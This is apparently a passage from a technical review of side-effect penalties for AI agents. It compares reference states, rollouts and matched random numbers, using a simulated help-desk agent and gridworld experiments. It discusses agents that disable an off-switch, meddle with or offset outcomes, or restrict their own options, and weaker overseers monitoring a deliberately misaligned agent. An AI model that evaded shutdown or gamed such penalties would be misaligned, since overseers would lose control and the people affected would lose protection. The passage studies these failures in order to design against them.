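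Krakovna and colleagues used a sequence of no-ops, which is easier to simulate than a run in which the agent was never deployed. *Low impact agency* suggests that for some systems the no-op could be an empty string of text. That would suit a language model, but the agent would still be deployed. In the help-desk example, the no-op run and the never-deployed run give the same result because the other actors do the same thing in every run. The results would differ if a coworker corrected the address on order 17 after learning that no agent was on duty. The address would then be correct in the never-deployed run, so the careful agent's deviation would be 0 instead of 1.

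*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses one set of probabilities for how the environment changes after each of the agent's actions, and a separate set for how it changes if nobody deploys the agent. The second set doesn't have to match the probabilities for any action, including a no-op.

An alternative is to compare how much value each course of events has for the designer, rather than how far apart two states are. An agent's performance counts as detrimental if the outcome is worth less to the designer than it would have been without the agent. An agent that corrects an address raises that value and has no reason to change the address back. But this comparison requires knowing the designer's preferences, which side-effect penalties are supposed to make unnecessary.

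In driving, much can depend on how "doing nothing" is defined. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human, even a do-nothing run that begins at the start of the episode ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues make a related point about the stepwise reference: if doing nothing on a winding road would wreck the car, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but concede that such defaults are hard to define without relying on a particular task.

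Rohin Shah and Krakovna have debated what the reference for a driver should be. Shah, who was interested in what people would call an impact, argued that the natural comparison is with what they expected the driver to do. If the comparison were with a driver who suddenly stops acting, every motorist who drives normally would have a huge impact on everyone else by not causing a pile-up. Krakovna replied that a do-nothing run would compare the driver with one who never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads would then be empty, so ordinary traffic would count as an impact on anyone who might otherwise have driven much faster.

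Using people's expectations avoids both results but is hard to implement. Krakovna pointed out that expectations are subjective, that collecting them takes a lot of human input, and that one person may hold conflicting expectations about the same event. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to implement the idea. He was not proposing it as a penalty, so the exchange is better evidence against treating inaction as neutral than for any particular replacement.

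A simulated office is easier in one respect, because the designer can choose the default and write it down. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach for agents that act on databases, ledgers and other systems that outsiders rely on. Under its definition, an action has side effects if it changes the likely state of those systems compared with a no-op and the agent cannot undo the change freely and at once. The parties can name the no-op in a contract.

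For each action, the contract also fixes a safe default in advance, which is the least committing action that serves the same intent. If the company running the agent could choose the default after seeing the charge, it would pick whichever one made the charge smallest. This safeguard matters for any do-nothing run, because whoever defines "nothing" also decides how large the agent's effects appear.

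No one appears to have published an experiment that penalizes a language-model agent for side effects measured against a do-nothing run. For now, predicting how this definition would affect such an agent's behavior means working through examples.

### The unstaffed desk

The do-nothing run has worked well as the reference at the help desk so far because the agent had one small job and other people did the rest. Suppose the agent is the only one answering customers overnight, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for clearing a queue of 60 tickets. Each answer adds a reply and changes the ticket's status, so clearing the queue changes 120 rows and brings a penalty of 1.20. The agent's total is −0.20, which is less than the 0 it would get for ignoring every customer.

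Lowering β makes the work worthwhile again but weakens the penalty for everything else. At 0.005 per row, clearing the queue leaves the agent with 0.40, and deleting an unrelated note adds a penalty of only 0.005. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant, where the reference is a plant that is not operating and the penalty depends on the mass of waste released. A high β shuts the plant down, and a low one may let it release toxic waste. They attribute this to a deviation measure that treats harmless and toxic waste alike. The choice of reference also contributes, because if the reference were a plant running normally, the usual waste would add no penalty.

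The idle agent scores 0, so the measure also doesn't penalize harm through neglect. If a customer writes that a medicine has not arrived and nobody answers, the unanswered ticket is in the do-nothing run as well, so it doesn't count against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because they want the reference to include bad outcomes that happen by default.

A reader of Vika's post asked whether killing someone by failing to act should be judged differently from other things that happen by default. She answered that if someone died when nobody had deployed the agent, the agent would not be responsible. She added that "killing" already implies responsibility, and that the question looks different if we instead describe someone dying while the agent does nothing.

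That answer is reasonable for an agent that a company adds to a desk other people already staff. It is much weaker if the agent has replaced the night clerk. Without the agent, the clerk would have answered the tickets, so a run in which the agent was never deployed would contain 60 answered customers. Against that reference, the idle agent's run differs in 120 rows and scores −1.20. The agent that clears the queue matches the clerk's status changes and differs only in the wording of its 60 replies, so it scores 0.40 at the original β. Using a run of no-ops as the reference reverses this ranking, because nobody answers the tickets in that run.

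If an agent has standing duties, the designer therefore has to either decide who would otherwise do the work and simulate that person, or include each duty in the task reward. Rewarding each duty keeps the reference simple, but it protects only the customers whose needs the designer thought of.

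## What does a step-by-step comparison fix, and what does it miss?

If we measure side effects against a run in which the agent does nothing, a change the task required counts as a deviation until the agent undoes it. The stepwise reference avoids this by comparing the state after each action with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only that action.

Suppose the help-desk agent corrects the address at step 3, and the coworker closes a ticket during the same step. The coworker would have closed the ticket anyway, so the two databases differ only in the address and the penalty is 0.01. At step 4 the agent does nothing. Both databases now contain the corrected address, so the penalty is 0. The careful agent finishes with 0.99.

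If the agent changes the address back at step 5, the reference already contains the new address, so the reversal counts as a second deviation and the score falls to 0.98. An agent that had corrected 50 addresses would lose another 0.50 by reverting them all, whereas it could gain 0.50 if it were compared with the do-nothing run. The agent also has no reason to delay its work, since a correction lowers the score by 0.01 whenever the agent makes it. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the agent receives the penalty for each change once, at the same moment as the reward for it, so it has no later penalty to avoid by undoing the change.

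An agent gains nothing by interfering here either, because an idle agent always matches this reference too. An agent that undoes all the overnight work writes 44 rows and finishes with 0.55.

### The comparison in Q-values

Turner and colleagues can make this comparison without constructing a reference state. They use Q-values. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under some other goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Their penalty is

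penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

This measure adds up, over all the other goals, how much more or less the agent could achieve after the action than after doing nothing for one step. The agent can learn the Q-values for acting and for doing nothing by trial and error, so it doesn't need a simulator that can replay the step without the action.

The researchers then divide the penalty by the total that the agent could earn after a no-op:

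total reward = task reward − β · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Without this division, doubling the rewards of the other goals would double the penalty, even though the size of those rewards is arbitrary. The division also limits how large β can usefully be. In most of their gridworlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. After that it can earn nothing under any other goal, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is 0 and the fraction equals 1. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − β, and the agent never finished when β was above 1.

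Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the same difference to language-model agents. They replaced the Q-values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and penalized an action for scoring differently from a safe default such as doing nothing. They also adjusted β during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one. On a modified version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target. The test used separate code-editing tasks, so it provides little evidence about environments that other actors change.

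### Tests in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five gridworlds. Two of them check for ordinary side effects, pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a human. The other three check for bad incentives:

- **Interference:** the agent can block the pallet on its way to the human.
- **Offset:** a vase moves towards a wall, where it will disappear. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase, and can then put it back.
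- **Correction:** the agent can disable the off-switch, which otherwise ends the episode after two steps.

An agent earned 1 point for completing the task. If it caused the side effect that the gridworld was designed to test, the researchers subtracted 2 points from its score, a penalty the agent did not see. An agent that completed the task but caused the side effect therefore scored −1.

One agent learned its Q-values without a model of the environment. It acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its learned values for another 2,000. The researchers averaged its scores over 50 trials. The other agents with a penalty planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model. To compute the penalty, they predicted the result of taking an action followed by no-ops up to step nine, and compared it with the reference.

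| Penalty | Reference state | Offset | Interference | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | pass | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility | starting state | pass | fail | fail |
| Attainable utility | do-nothing run | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility | stepwise, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, no model | stepwise, without rollouts | pass | pass | fail |
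| Attainable utility, losses only | stepwise, with rollouts | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | do-nothing run | fail | pass | fail |

The three agents that used plain attainable utility with a model differed only in their reference state. The agent measured against the starting state blocked the pallet. The agent measured against the do-nothing run rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt.

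The agent without a penalty also passed Offset and Interference, so passing them shows only that a penalty has not introduced a new fault. The penalty helped in the crate and human gridworlds, where the agent without one failed and all the others passed. The comparison between references is also coarse, because Turner and colleagues report it as a pass or a fail for each gridworld, and the 50-trial average covers only the agent without a model.

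Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern for offsetting. In their Vase gridworld, all eight deviation measures behaved well with the stepwise reference. Plain unreachability still failed in their Box gridworld, because the fault there lies in the deviation measure itself.

Both sets of experiments are from 2019 or earlier, and researchers have done little to repeat them with language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that work on these agents has mostly examined side effects at evaluation time, for example by having a language model imitate real tools so that risky actions do no harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says the penalties have not spread partly because they require the designer to observe the state of the environment. That is impossible in most open-ended settings but easy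 in a simulated office.

### Effects that arrive later

The meddling agent scores 0.98 against the stepwise reference, the same as the careless one. The meddling agent changes the address and the setting that controls the nightly job, so its penalty covers two rows. The job is already off in both versions of the database when it is due to run, whether or not the agent takes its latest action. The 40 tickets stay unarchived in the reference too, so they never count against the agent.

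Q-values take the future into account but don't solve this problem, as Turner and colleagues show with the off-switch. Suppose the only other goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent stays on, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can get a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ) = 250 under this goal. If it takes a no-op, it will soon be shut off unless it acts. But the Q-value of the no-op is 249, because it assumes that the agent will pursue the goal as well as it can from the next step on, and so will disable the switch then. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would make it 250. This is why the agent without a model failed Correction.

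### Rollouts from both states

To fix this, the simulator runs a copy of the database forward from each of the two states, with the agent idle, and then compares the copies.

When the meddling agent switches off the nightly job, the two copies at first differ in one row, the setting. By morning, the job has archived 40 tickets in the copy where the agent skipped the action and none in the other, so the copies differ in 41 rows. The address brings the total to 42.

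| Agent | Rows counted without rollouts | Reward after penalty | Rows counted with rollouts | Reward after penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Careless | 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Meddling | 2 | 0.98 | 42 | 0.58 |

With rollouts, these three scores are the same as those measured against the do-nothing run.

The table assumes that the designer compares the copies once, in the morning. Turner and colleagues also compare at a single later moment. This is simple to compute, but it misses any effect that appears after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over the whole rollout. Applied to a row count, their method gives

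charge = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · d(sₖ; mₖ)

Here sₖ is the current state after k more no-ops, and mₖ is what that state would be if the agent had skipped its latest action, for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The weights (1 − γ) · γᵏ add up to 1, so a lasting change that is visible from the start, such as the deleted note, still counts as one row.

Later effects count for less. If the job is due n steps after the agent switches it off, the copies differ in one row before then and in 41 rows from then on, and the formula gives

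charge = 1 + 40 · γⁿ

With γ at 0.99, this is about 37 rows if the job is due in 10 steps and about 16 if it is due in 100. It approaches 41 only as γ approaches 1. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty for switching the job off by doing so early in the day. When an episode has a clear end, as at the help desk, comparing the copies at the end avoids this problem.

Lindner and colleagues object that an idle rollout doesn't let the agent finish what it has started. If the agent jumps, the rollout predicts what happens if the agent never prepares to land. They suggest developing other ways for the agent to act during the rollout, such as following its current policy.

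### What rollouts still miss

A rollout counts a delayed effect when the agent sets it in motion, but gives the agent no reason to prevent it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this in their 2020 paper with an agent that has to go to a store.

The agent has to open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, but the agent can close the door once it is outside. The agent receives the penalty for breaking the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout from that state ends with a broken vase, while the rollout from the state in which it did nothing ends with an intact one. Once the agent is outside, leaving the door open adds no further penalty, because the vase will break unless the agent acts. Closing the door would take an extra step and wouldn't remove the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks.

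Measuring side effects against a run in which the agent stays in the house and does nothing would give it a reason to close the door, because in that run the door stays closed and the vase stays intact.

Krakovna gives a second example in her 2020 forum post. An agent drives a car along a straight road and earns its reward at the far end. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The rollout predicts the collision when the agent accelerates, so the agent receives the penalty then, whether or not it later stops. As the car approaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it adds no penalty. Braking changes that outcome and probably does add one.

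The same thing can happen at the help desk. Suppose an agent can correct the address only while the nightly job is paused, and it can resume the job afterwards, before the job is due. It earns the reward of 1 as soon as the address is correct. These are its scores if it leaves the job paused and if it resumes it:

| Reference state | Leaves the job paused | Resumes the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do-nothing run | 0.58 | 0.99 |
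| Stepwise, without rollouts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 0.58 | 0.17 |

With rollouts, pausing the job counts as 41 rows and the address as one. Resuming the job counts as another 41, because the two copies again differ in the setting and the 40 tickets, though now the tickets are archived in the agent's copy. This raises the penalty from 42 to 83, even though resuming the job repairs the only damage the agent did.

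A deviation measure that counts only losses might not penalize resuming the job, but it would give the agent no reason to resume it either. Letting the agent follow its own policy in the rollout, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would not be enough if the other copy still assumes an idle agent, because the job stays paused in that copy and resuming it still counts as a deviation of 41 rows.

The fault arises because the stepwise reference assumes, as Turner and colleagues noted, that other processes keep adjusting to the agent. That is reasonable for a coworker who notices a change and adapts to it. But the stepwise comparison treats everything in place one step ago as properly arranged, including a door the agent left open.

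In the discussion under Krakovna's post, a reader suggested comparing the next state with the current one, since killing a pedestrian is a bigger change than braking. The objection was that such an agent would resist being shut down, because going from on to off would count as a large change. At the help desk, this comparison would also bring back the main fault of the starting-state reference, since the agent would gain by switching off the nightly job.

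### Between one step and a whole episode

Krakovna presents these examples as a tradeoff. The stepwise reference avoids offsetting because it drops each effect from the comparison once the agent has been penalized for it. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by undoing a delayed effect before that effect does harm. With the do-nothing run as the reference, every effect stays in the comparison, so the agent has a reason to close the door, but it may also have a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

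Krakovna and colleagues changed their recommendation as a result. In the 2019 revision of their first paper, they proposed the stepwise reference with rollouts. In their 2020 paper, they recommended the do-nothing run and relied on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its task. Lindner and colleagues were satisfied with neither and called for a new reference.

Two proposals lie between these references. Both restart the do-nothing run during the episode, but less often than at every step.

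Krakovna's hybrid, which restarts the comparison run at each task reward, handles both of her examples. The agent closes the door before it reaches the store and stops at the light before it reaches the end of the road, so the comparison run still begins from a time before the agent did anything. Undoing the danger therefore lowers the penalty.

The hybrid does not help if the agent has to clean up after the reward. The agent that pauses the nightly job earns its reward when the address becomes correct, while the job is still paused. A rollout at the restart shows 42 differing rows. The new do-nothing run begins with the job paused, so resuming the job adds 41 more differing rows, and the agent again scores 0.17. If the designer gives the reward at the end of the episode, the do-nothing run doesn't restart partway through, and the agent scores 0.99.

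*Low impact agency* describes a version with a fixed window, in which the agent chooses a whole plan for the next few steps and the result is compared with what would happen if it did nothing for those steps. If the window covers pausing the job, correcting the address and resuming the job, only the change of address counts. The review points out that this version has the faults of both references, since the agent can offset its task within the window and ignore delayed effects that arrive after it, but suggests that the compromise may still be desirable. The window has to be long enough for the cleanup but too short for the agent to collect its reward and undo the task, and there may be no such length.

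One advantage of the stepwise reference over these alternatives is the Markov property, meaning the penalty depends only on the latest step, not on how the agent got there or how long it took. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on this property.

Comparing against a do-nothing run breaks this rule. Suppose the nightly job is off and nobody has archived anything. Early in the evening, the database differs from the do-nothing run by one row, the setting. After the job has run in that reference run, the same database differs by 41 rows. Tabular Q-learning uses the same table entries for both cases unless the designer includes the time in the state. The hybrid needs even more information, because its penalty also depends on the state at the last reward.

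Krakovna suggests two ways to restore the property. The designer could pick one state at random from the do-nothing run and use it as the reference throughout the episode, or compute a single penalty for the whole episode by comparing a simulated run of the agent's policy with the do-nothing run. The single penalty requires a complete model of the environment, whereas idle rollouts only require predicting what happens when the agent does nothing. For an agent in a simulator, the simulator is that complete model.

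### Agents that restrict themselves

Another objection concerns consistency over time. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Stuart Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent can be exploited, because it can lose reward to the environment and get nothing in return.

In his example, a robot on a grid has to reach a blue button, which is eight steps away and gives a reward of r. The penalty is attainable utility with a single other goal, reaching a red button that gives a reward of p. The red button isn't part of the robot's task, but the direct route to the blue one passes close to it. Moving closer to the red button raises the reward the robot could get from the other goal and moving away lowers it, and both changes add to the penalty.

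The robot starts seven steps from the red button and comes within three steps of it on the direct route. A 46-step detour takes it as far as 30 steps away. The robot can also block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for n turns, where n is more than 30. The block makes the red button almost worthless under the other goal, and after that it doesn't matter where the robot walks.

| Option | Total value | With γ = 0.8, r = 2, p = 1 and n = 31 |
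| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | r · γ⁸ − 2p · (γ³ − γ⁷) | −0.27 |
| Detour | r · γ⁴⁶ − 2p · (γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.42 |
| Block, then direct route | r · γ⁸ − p · (γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) | 0.13 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the robot does best by blocking itself first, but the size of the effect depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, a 31-turn block adds a penalty of about 0.22, compared with about 0.08 for the direct route without a block, so the robot would gain only from a shorter block.

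The robot was never going to go south to the red button, so the block affects only choices it could have made but wouldn't have. The penalty takes those choices into account.

The argument was first made against the stepwise reference, but it also applies to the other two. Whether the reference is the starting state or the do-nothing run, the reference robot stays seven steps from the red button. The real robot receives a penalty for being closer or further away than that, so it would give up some reward to make sure it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

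Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change its penalty by changing what it is able to do. If the measure doesn't involve the agent's possible actions, all three penalties are ordinary reward functions, and the agent has no reason to restrict itself. The help desk's row count meets this condition, but relative reachability doesn't, because it depends on which states the agent is able to reach.

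Armstrong qualifies the formal side of this result by noting that an agent could put itself in a state where an action has no effect, instead of removing the action from its list. A designer who describes the restriction this way can call the agent time-consistent, since it never formally limits its choices, but in practice it has done the same thing as an agent that removes the action.

Self-restriction can also be useful. A reader commenting on Armstrong's first post pointed out that it may give an agent a narrow ability instead of power in general, which is sometimes what people want. Suppose a help-desk agent needs administrator access to correct an address. An attainable utility measure would add a large penalty for the access, because it would help with almost any other goal. The agent could reduce that penalty by first restricting itself to editing addresses. An office manager might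 welcome this, but the agent would then be unable to delete a duplicate record if someone later asked it to.

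## How can the comparison be made fair when events are random?

So far, every comparison with a second run has assumed that chance events come out the same in both runs. If they don't, the runs differ for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the penalty includes those differences.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with an agent in a room that contains a vase. A visitor who walks in knocks the vase over 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

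Suppose the penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in one state and intact in the other. The designer could compare the agent's run with the average outcome of doing nothing. If the vase breaks 10% of the time when the agent does nothing, that average is 0.1, where 0 means intact and 1 means broken. An intact vase then gets a penalty of 0.1 and a broken one 0.9. If the agent leaves the visitor alone, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it stops every visitor at the door, the vase is always intact and the penalty is 0.10, so the agent lowers its expected penalty by interfering.

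Comparing the agent's run with a single do-nothing run that has its own chance events gives the same figures. The vase breaks in exactly one of the two runs 18% of the time if the agent leaves the visitor alone, and 10% of the time if it stops the visitor. The result changes only if both runs use the same random seed, so that the same visitor stumbles in both.

| Reference | Leaves the visitor alone | Stops every visitor | Breaks the vase itself |
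| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average outcome of doing nothing | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Independent do-nothing run | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Do-nothing run with the same seed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Averaging over more do-nothing runs doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of the 10%. The problem also arises at other probabilities, because the agent can lower its expected penalty by making the more likely outcome certain. Suppose the visitor breaks the vase with probability p. Leaving the visitor alone has an expected penalty of 2p(1 − p), and stopping the visitor has a penalty of p, which is lower when p is below one half. When p is above one half, the agent does better by breaking the vase itself, for a penalty of 1 − p.

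The same thing happens at the help desk if, on top of the usual 44 changes, 100 customers each have a 10% chance of confirming a delivery slot overnight, and each confirmation changes one row. The careful agent's run then differs from an independent do-nothing run in 18 confirmation rows on average, which lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.81. An agent that corrects the address but also closes the confirmation page differs in 12 rows on average (the address, the page's setting and the 10 missing confirmations), so it scores 0.88. With the same seed in both runs, the careful agent scores 0.99 again and the other agent still scores 0.88.

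Fixing the seed also extends to random environments the guarantee that Krakovna and colleagues proved for deterministic ones. The simulation is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the guarantee holds for every seed and therefore on average. For this reason, they suggest defining interference separately for each seed, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

### Keeping chance events matched

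A simulator usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a seed into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. Each draw takes the next number in the sequence. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence, but they may use a given number for different events.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain how using the same random numbers in both runs goes wrong in simulated epidemics, where researchers run the same outbreak with and without a vaccine. Their smallest example has two people. Without the vaccine, the first number decides that person 1 is infected, the second sets the incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 is infected. If the vaccine protects person 1, the simulator draws no incubation time, so the second number decides whether person 2 is infected. Person 2 may then be infected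 in one run but not the other, although the model contains no link between the two people.

At the help desk, the simulator might draw a random response time for each of the agent's tool calls. Correcting the address would then use up the random number that the first customer gets in the do-nothing run, so that customer and every later one would get different numbers. From then on the runs are effectively independent even though they share a seed, and the careful agent is back at 0.81.

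A common remedy is to give each type of event its own sequence of random numbers, or stream, so that the agent's response times no longer affect the customers. Buffalo and colleagues call this coarse, because draws can still shift within a stream. If the agent's actions mean that customer 5 never needs a second draw, customers 6 to 100 all get different numbers. Giving each actor a separate stream for each type of event limits any shift to that actor's own later draws.

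Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, give each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and set the stream's position at each time step based only on the step number. The simulator may draw one batch from each stream per step, and each simulated person uses the number at their own place in the batch. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

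Buffalo and colleagues do away with the sequence. They compute each random number directly from the seed and the name of the event:

random number = g(seed, event name)

The function g is a counter-based generator. It turns its inputs into a number that looks random, and it always returns the same number for the same inputs. At the help desk, customer 12 confirms on night 3 if g(seed, "confirm, customer 12, night 3") is below 0.10. The agent cannot change this number, no matter how many other random draws its actions cause.

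The designer still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient whose scheduled examination is with one health worker in the first run and another in the second. If the event's name contains only the patient and the appointment, the examination gets the same random number with either worker. That assumes the model already accounts for every relevant difference between the workers. If the name also includes the worker, the two examinations get separate numbers. The same choice arises at a help desk when a customer's call reaches a different coworker because the agent has changed who is free. Buffalo and colleagues stress that the modeler has to make this choice and cannot automate it.

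They also describe a way to detect misaligned random-number streams, using a placebo vaccine that has no effect but requires extra draws. If the outbreak changes, the draws have shifted. The equivalent for an office agent is a run in which it only reads records. If the final database differs from that of the do-nothing run in anything but a log of the reads, something has shifted, though a match doesn't rule out shifts in other runs. Repeating the do-nothing run would not reveal this fault, because idle runs all draw their numbers in the same order.

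### Customers played by a language model

Named events are enough for actors that follow fixed rules. If a language model plays the customer, its replies also vary by chance, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The designer can fix those draws with a seed, or avoid them by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding).

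Neither method guarantees the same reply twice. Greedy decoding can give different results from run to run because of limited numerical precision, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the variation to how servers batch requests. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. A simulated customer's reply can therefore depend on what other people asked the same server at that moment.

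These differences are small, but they matter most where the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several models and types of hardware, and found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A customer wavering over a refund is therefore probably more likely to answer differently in the second run than one who has firmly decided. Since each message becomes part of the conversation, one changed word can alter everything that follows.

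How much of this randomness a designer can control depends on who runs the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets developers set a seed and returns a fingerprint that helps them notice changes in its system, but OpenAI warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs. A designer who runs an open model has more control. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. The model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but its throughput (the amount of text it can process in a given time) fell by about 61.5%.

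A solution that takes less computation is to store replies. The simulator saves every reply from the do-nothing run with the exact text that prompted it, and reuses the reply whenever the same text comes up in the agent's run. Customers the agent has not affected then behave identically in both runs. If the agent has written to a customer, the prompt is different and has no stored reply, so the designer needs another rule for those customers.

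### Measuring the noise floor

Some mismatch usually remains. The designer can measure it by repeating the do-nothing run several times with the same seed and counting the rows that differ between each pair of runs. The average is the noise floor, the deviation measured when the agent does nothing. If the ten pairs from five runs differ by 3 rows on average, the careful agent's deviation will be about 4 rows instead of 1, and a single run will not reliably distinguish it from the careless agent, which changes only one more row.

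Repeating the measurement with different seeds shows the total randomness in the office. In the delivery-slot example, runs with different seeds differ by 18 rows on average. If runs with the same seed differ by 3, matching seeds has removed most of the randomness but not all.

Subtracting the noise floor from every penalty doesn't change the agent's incentives, because every agent's penalty falls by the same amount. An agent that shuts down a source of noise still scores better than one that leaves it alone. If the designer also sets negative results to zero, the agent can damage a few rows without penalty. It is better to look at which rows differ and fix the cause. Khurdi's replays were a check of this kind, and only timestamps differed.

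A simulator can repeat the same mistake every time, so a low noise floor does not mean the simulation is accurate. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a paper on AI models that generate simulated worlds, recommends reporting reproducibility across repeated runs separately from consistency over long runs, because neither is evidence for the other.

### When a language model simulates the office

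Some researchers simulate the software as well as the customers, using a language model to predict what each tool call would return and how it would change the stored data. This saves the work of building an environment, but the predictions are a poor basis for measuring side effects.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. It gave each model the current state, the call and the tool's code, so that the model had nothing to remember, and checked the model's prediction against the result of running the code. The models predicted the new state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases when the call should have left the data unchanged, but in only 10% to 23% of cases when the call changed something. For calls with exactly five changes, no model got more than 4% right.

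These figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because the models ran without extended reasoning and some of the data included clock times they could not have predicted. But other errors affect what a side-effect penalty has to measure. The models systematically left out secondary changes that followed from the main one. Among calls with at least three changes where the predicted stored data was wrong, four of the models still gave the agent the correct reply 50% to 64% of the time.

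A simulator like this could switch off the nightly job and then archive the tickets anyway, which would hide the meddling agent's damage. It could also make a mistake in the agent's run that it doesn't make in the do-nothing run, and the agent would be penalized for it. Training helps a little. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of all 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven.

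In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had better results in simpler environments. They trained two small models to simulate environments, using tens of thousands of recorded episodes, then let agents act in the simulations and replayed their actions in the real environments. In three text games with clear rules, the actions replayed from one model's simulations succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In WebShop, a simulated online store with much more varied content, the figure was 67%.

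Small errors also add up over a long run. In a text game about science experiments, the same model predicted 98.6% of single steps correctly. If its errors were independent, it would simulate a 40-step run without a mistake only about 57% of the time, and both an agent's run and a do-nothing run of that length about a third of the time. Neither paper used its simulators to compute a side-effect penalty. A designer who wants to do so can avoid most of these errors by keeping the state in a real database, writing the jobs and tools as ordinary code, and using a language model only for what the customers write.

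### When any action changes everything

Matching the random numbers removes differences that the agent did not cause. Other differences follow from the agent's actions, but nobody minds them.

Suppose the help desk assigns tickets to three coworkers in rotation, and correcting the address advances the rotation by one place. Each of the 120 later tickets then goes to a different coworker than in the do-nothing run. The careful agent's deviation is 121 rows and its score is −0.21. An idle agent scores 0, so an agent trained with this penalty learns to leave the address uncorrected.

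Lindner and colleagues describe this as a general problem in chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow until the whole state is different. Nearly every action then has a large penalty under both the do-nothing and the stepwise reference. As in their chemical-plant example, no value of β both lets the agent work and prevents real damage. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a small action still makes the two runs diverge.

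How serious this problem is depends on which actions set off the changes. The penalty doesn't interfere with normal work if the environment reacts strongly only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, but the agent cannot do its job if the environment reacts strongly to something as ordinary as moving. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting consequences, because a less capable agent would not foresee most of the changes. They do not recommend limiting an agent's ability to predict, since it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

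One way to reduce the problem is to compare coarser features of the state, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommended for the do-nothing comparison. At the help desk, the designer could compare how many tickets each coworker receives instead of who gets each ticket. Every coworker still receives 40 of the 120 tickets, so the careful agent's deviation returns to 1 and its score to 0.99. But the counts would not reveal an agent that gave all the angriest customers to a trainee while keeping the totals equal.

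Lindner and colleagues see two further weaknesses in relying on coarse features. Small disturbances can eventually affect coarse features too, and an advanced agent might change its own description of the environment, so the designer would no longer control it. They think the deviation measure has to solve the problem, because it is the part of the penalty that can treat a change in the weather differently from a hurricane.

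### SafeLife

The largest experiments on side effects in a random, partly chaotic environment come from SafeLife, a set of gridworlds based on Conway's Game of Life and introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). In that game, each cell is alive or dead, and the number of living neighbors determines whether it stays that way. The agent earns points for building patterns of live cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The boards also contain green patterns that are easily destroyed and don't affect the reward. Some boards have "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random.

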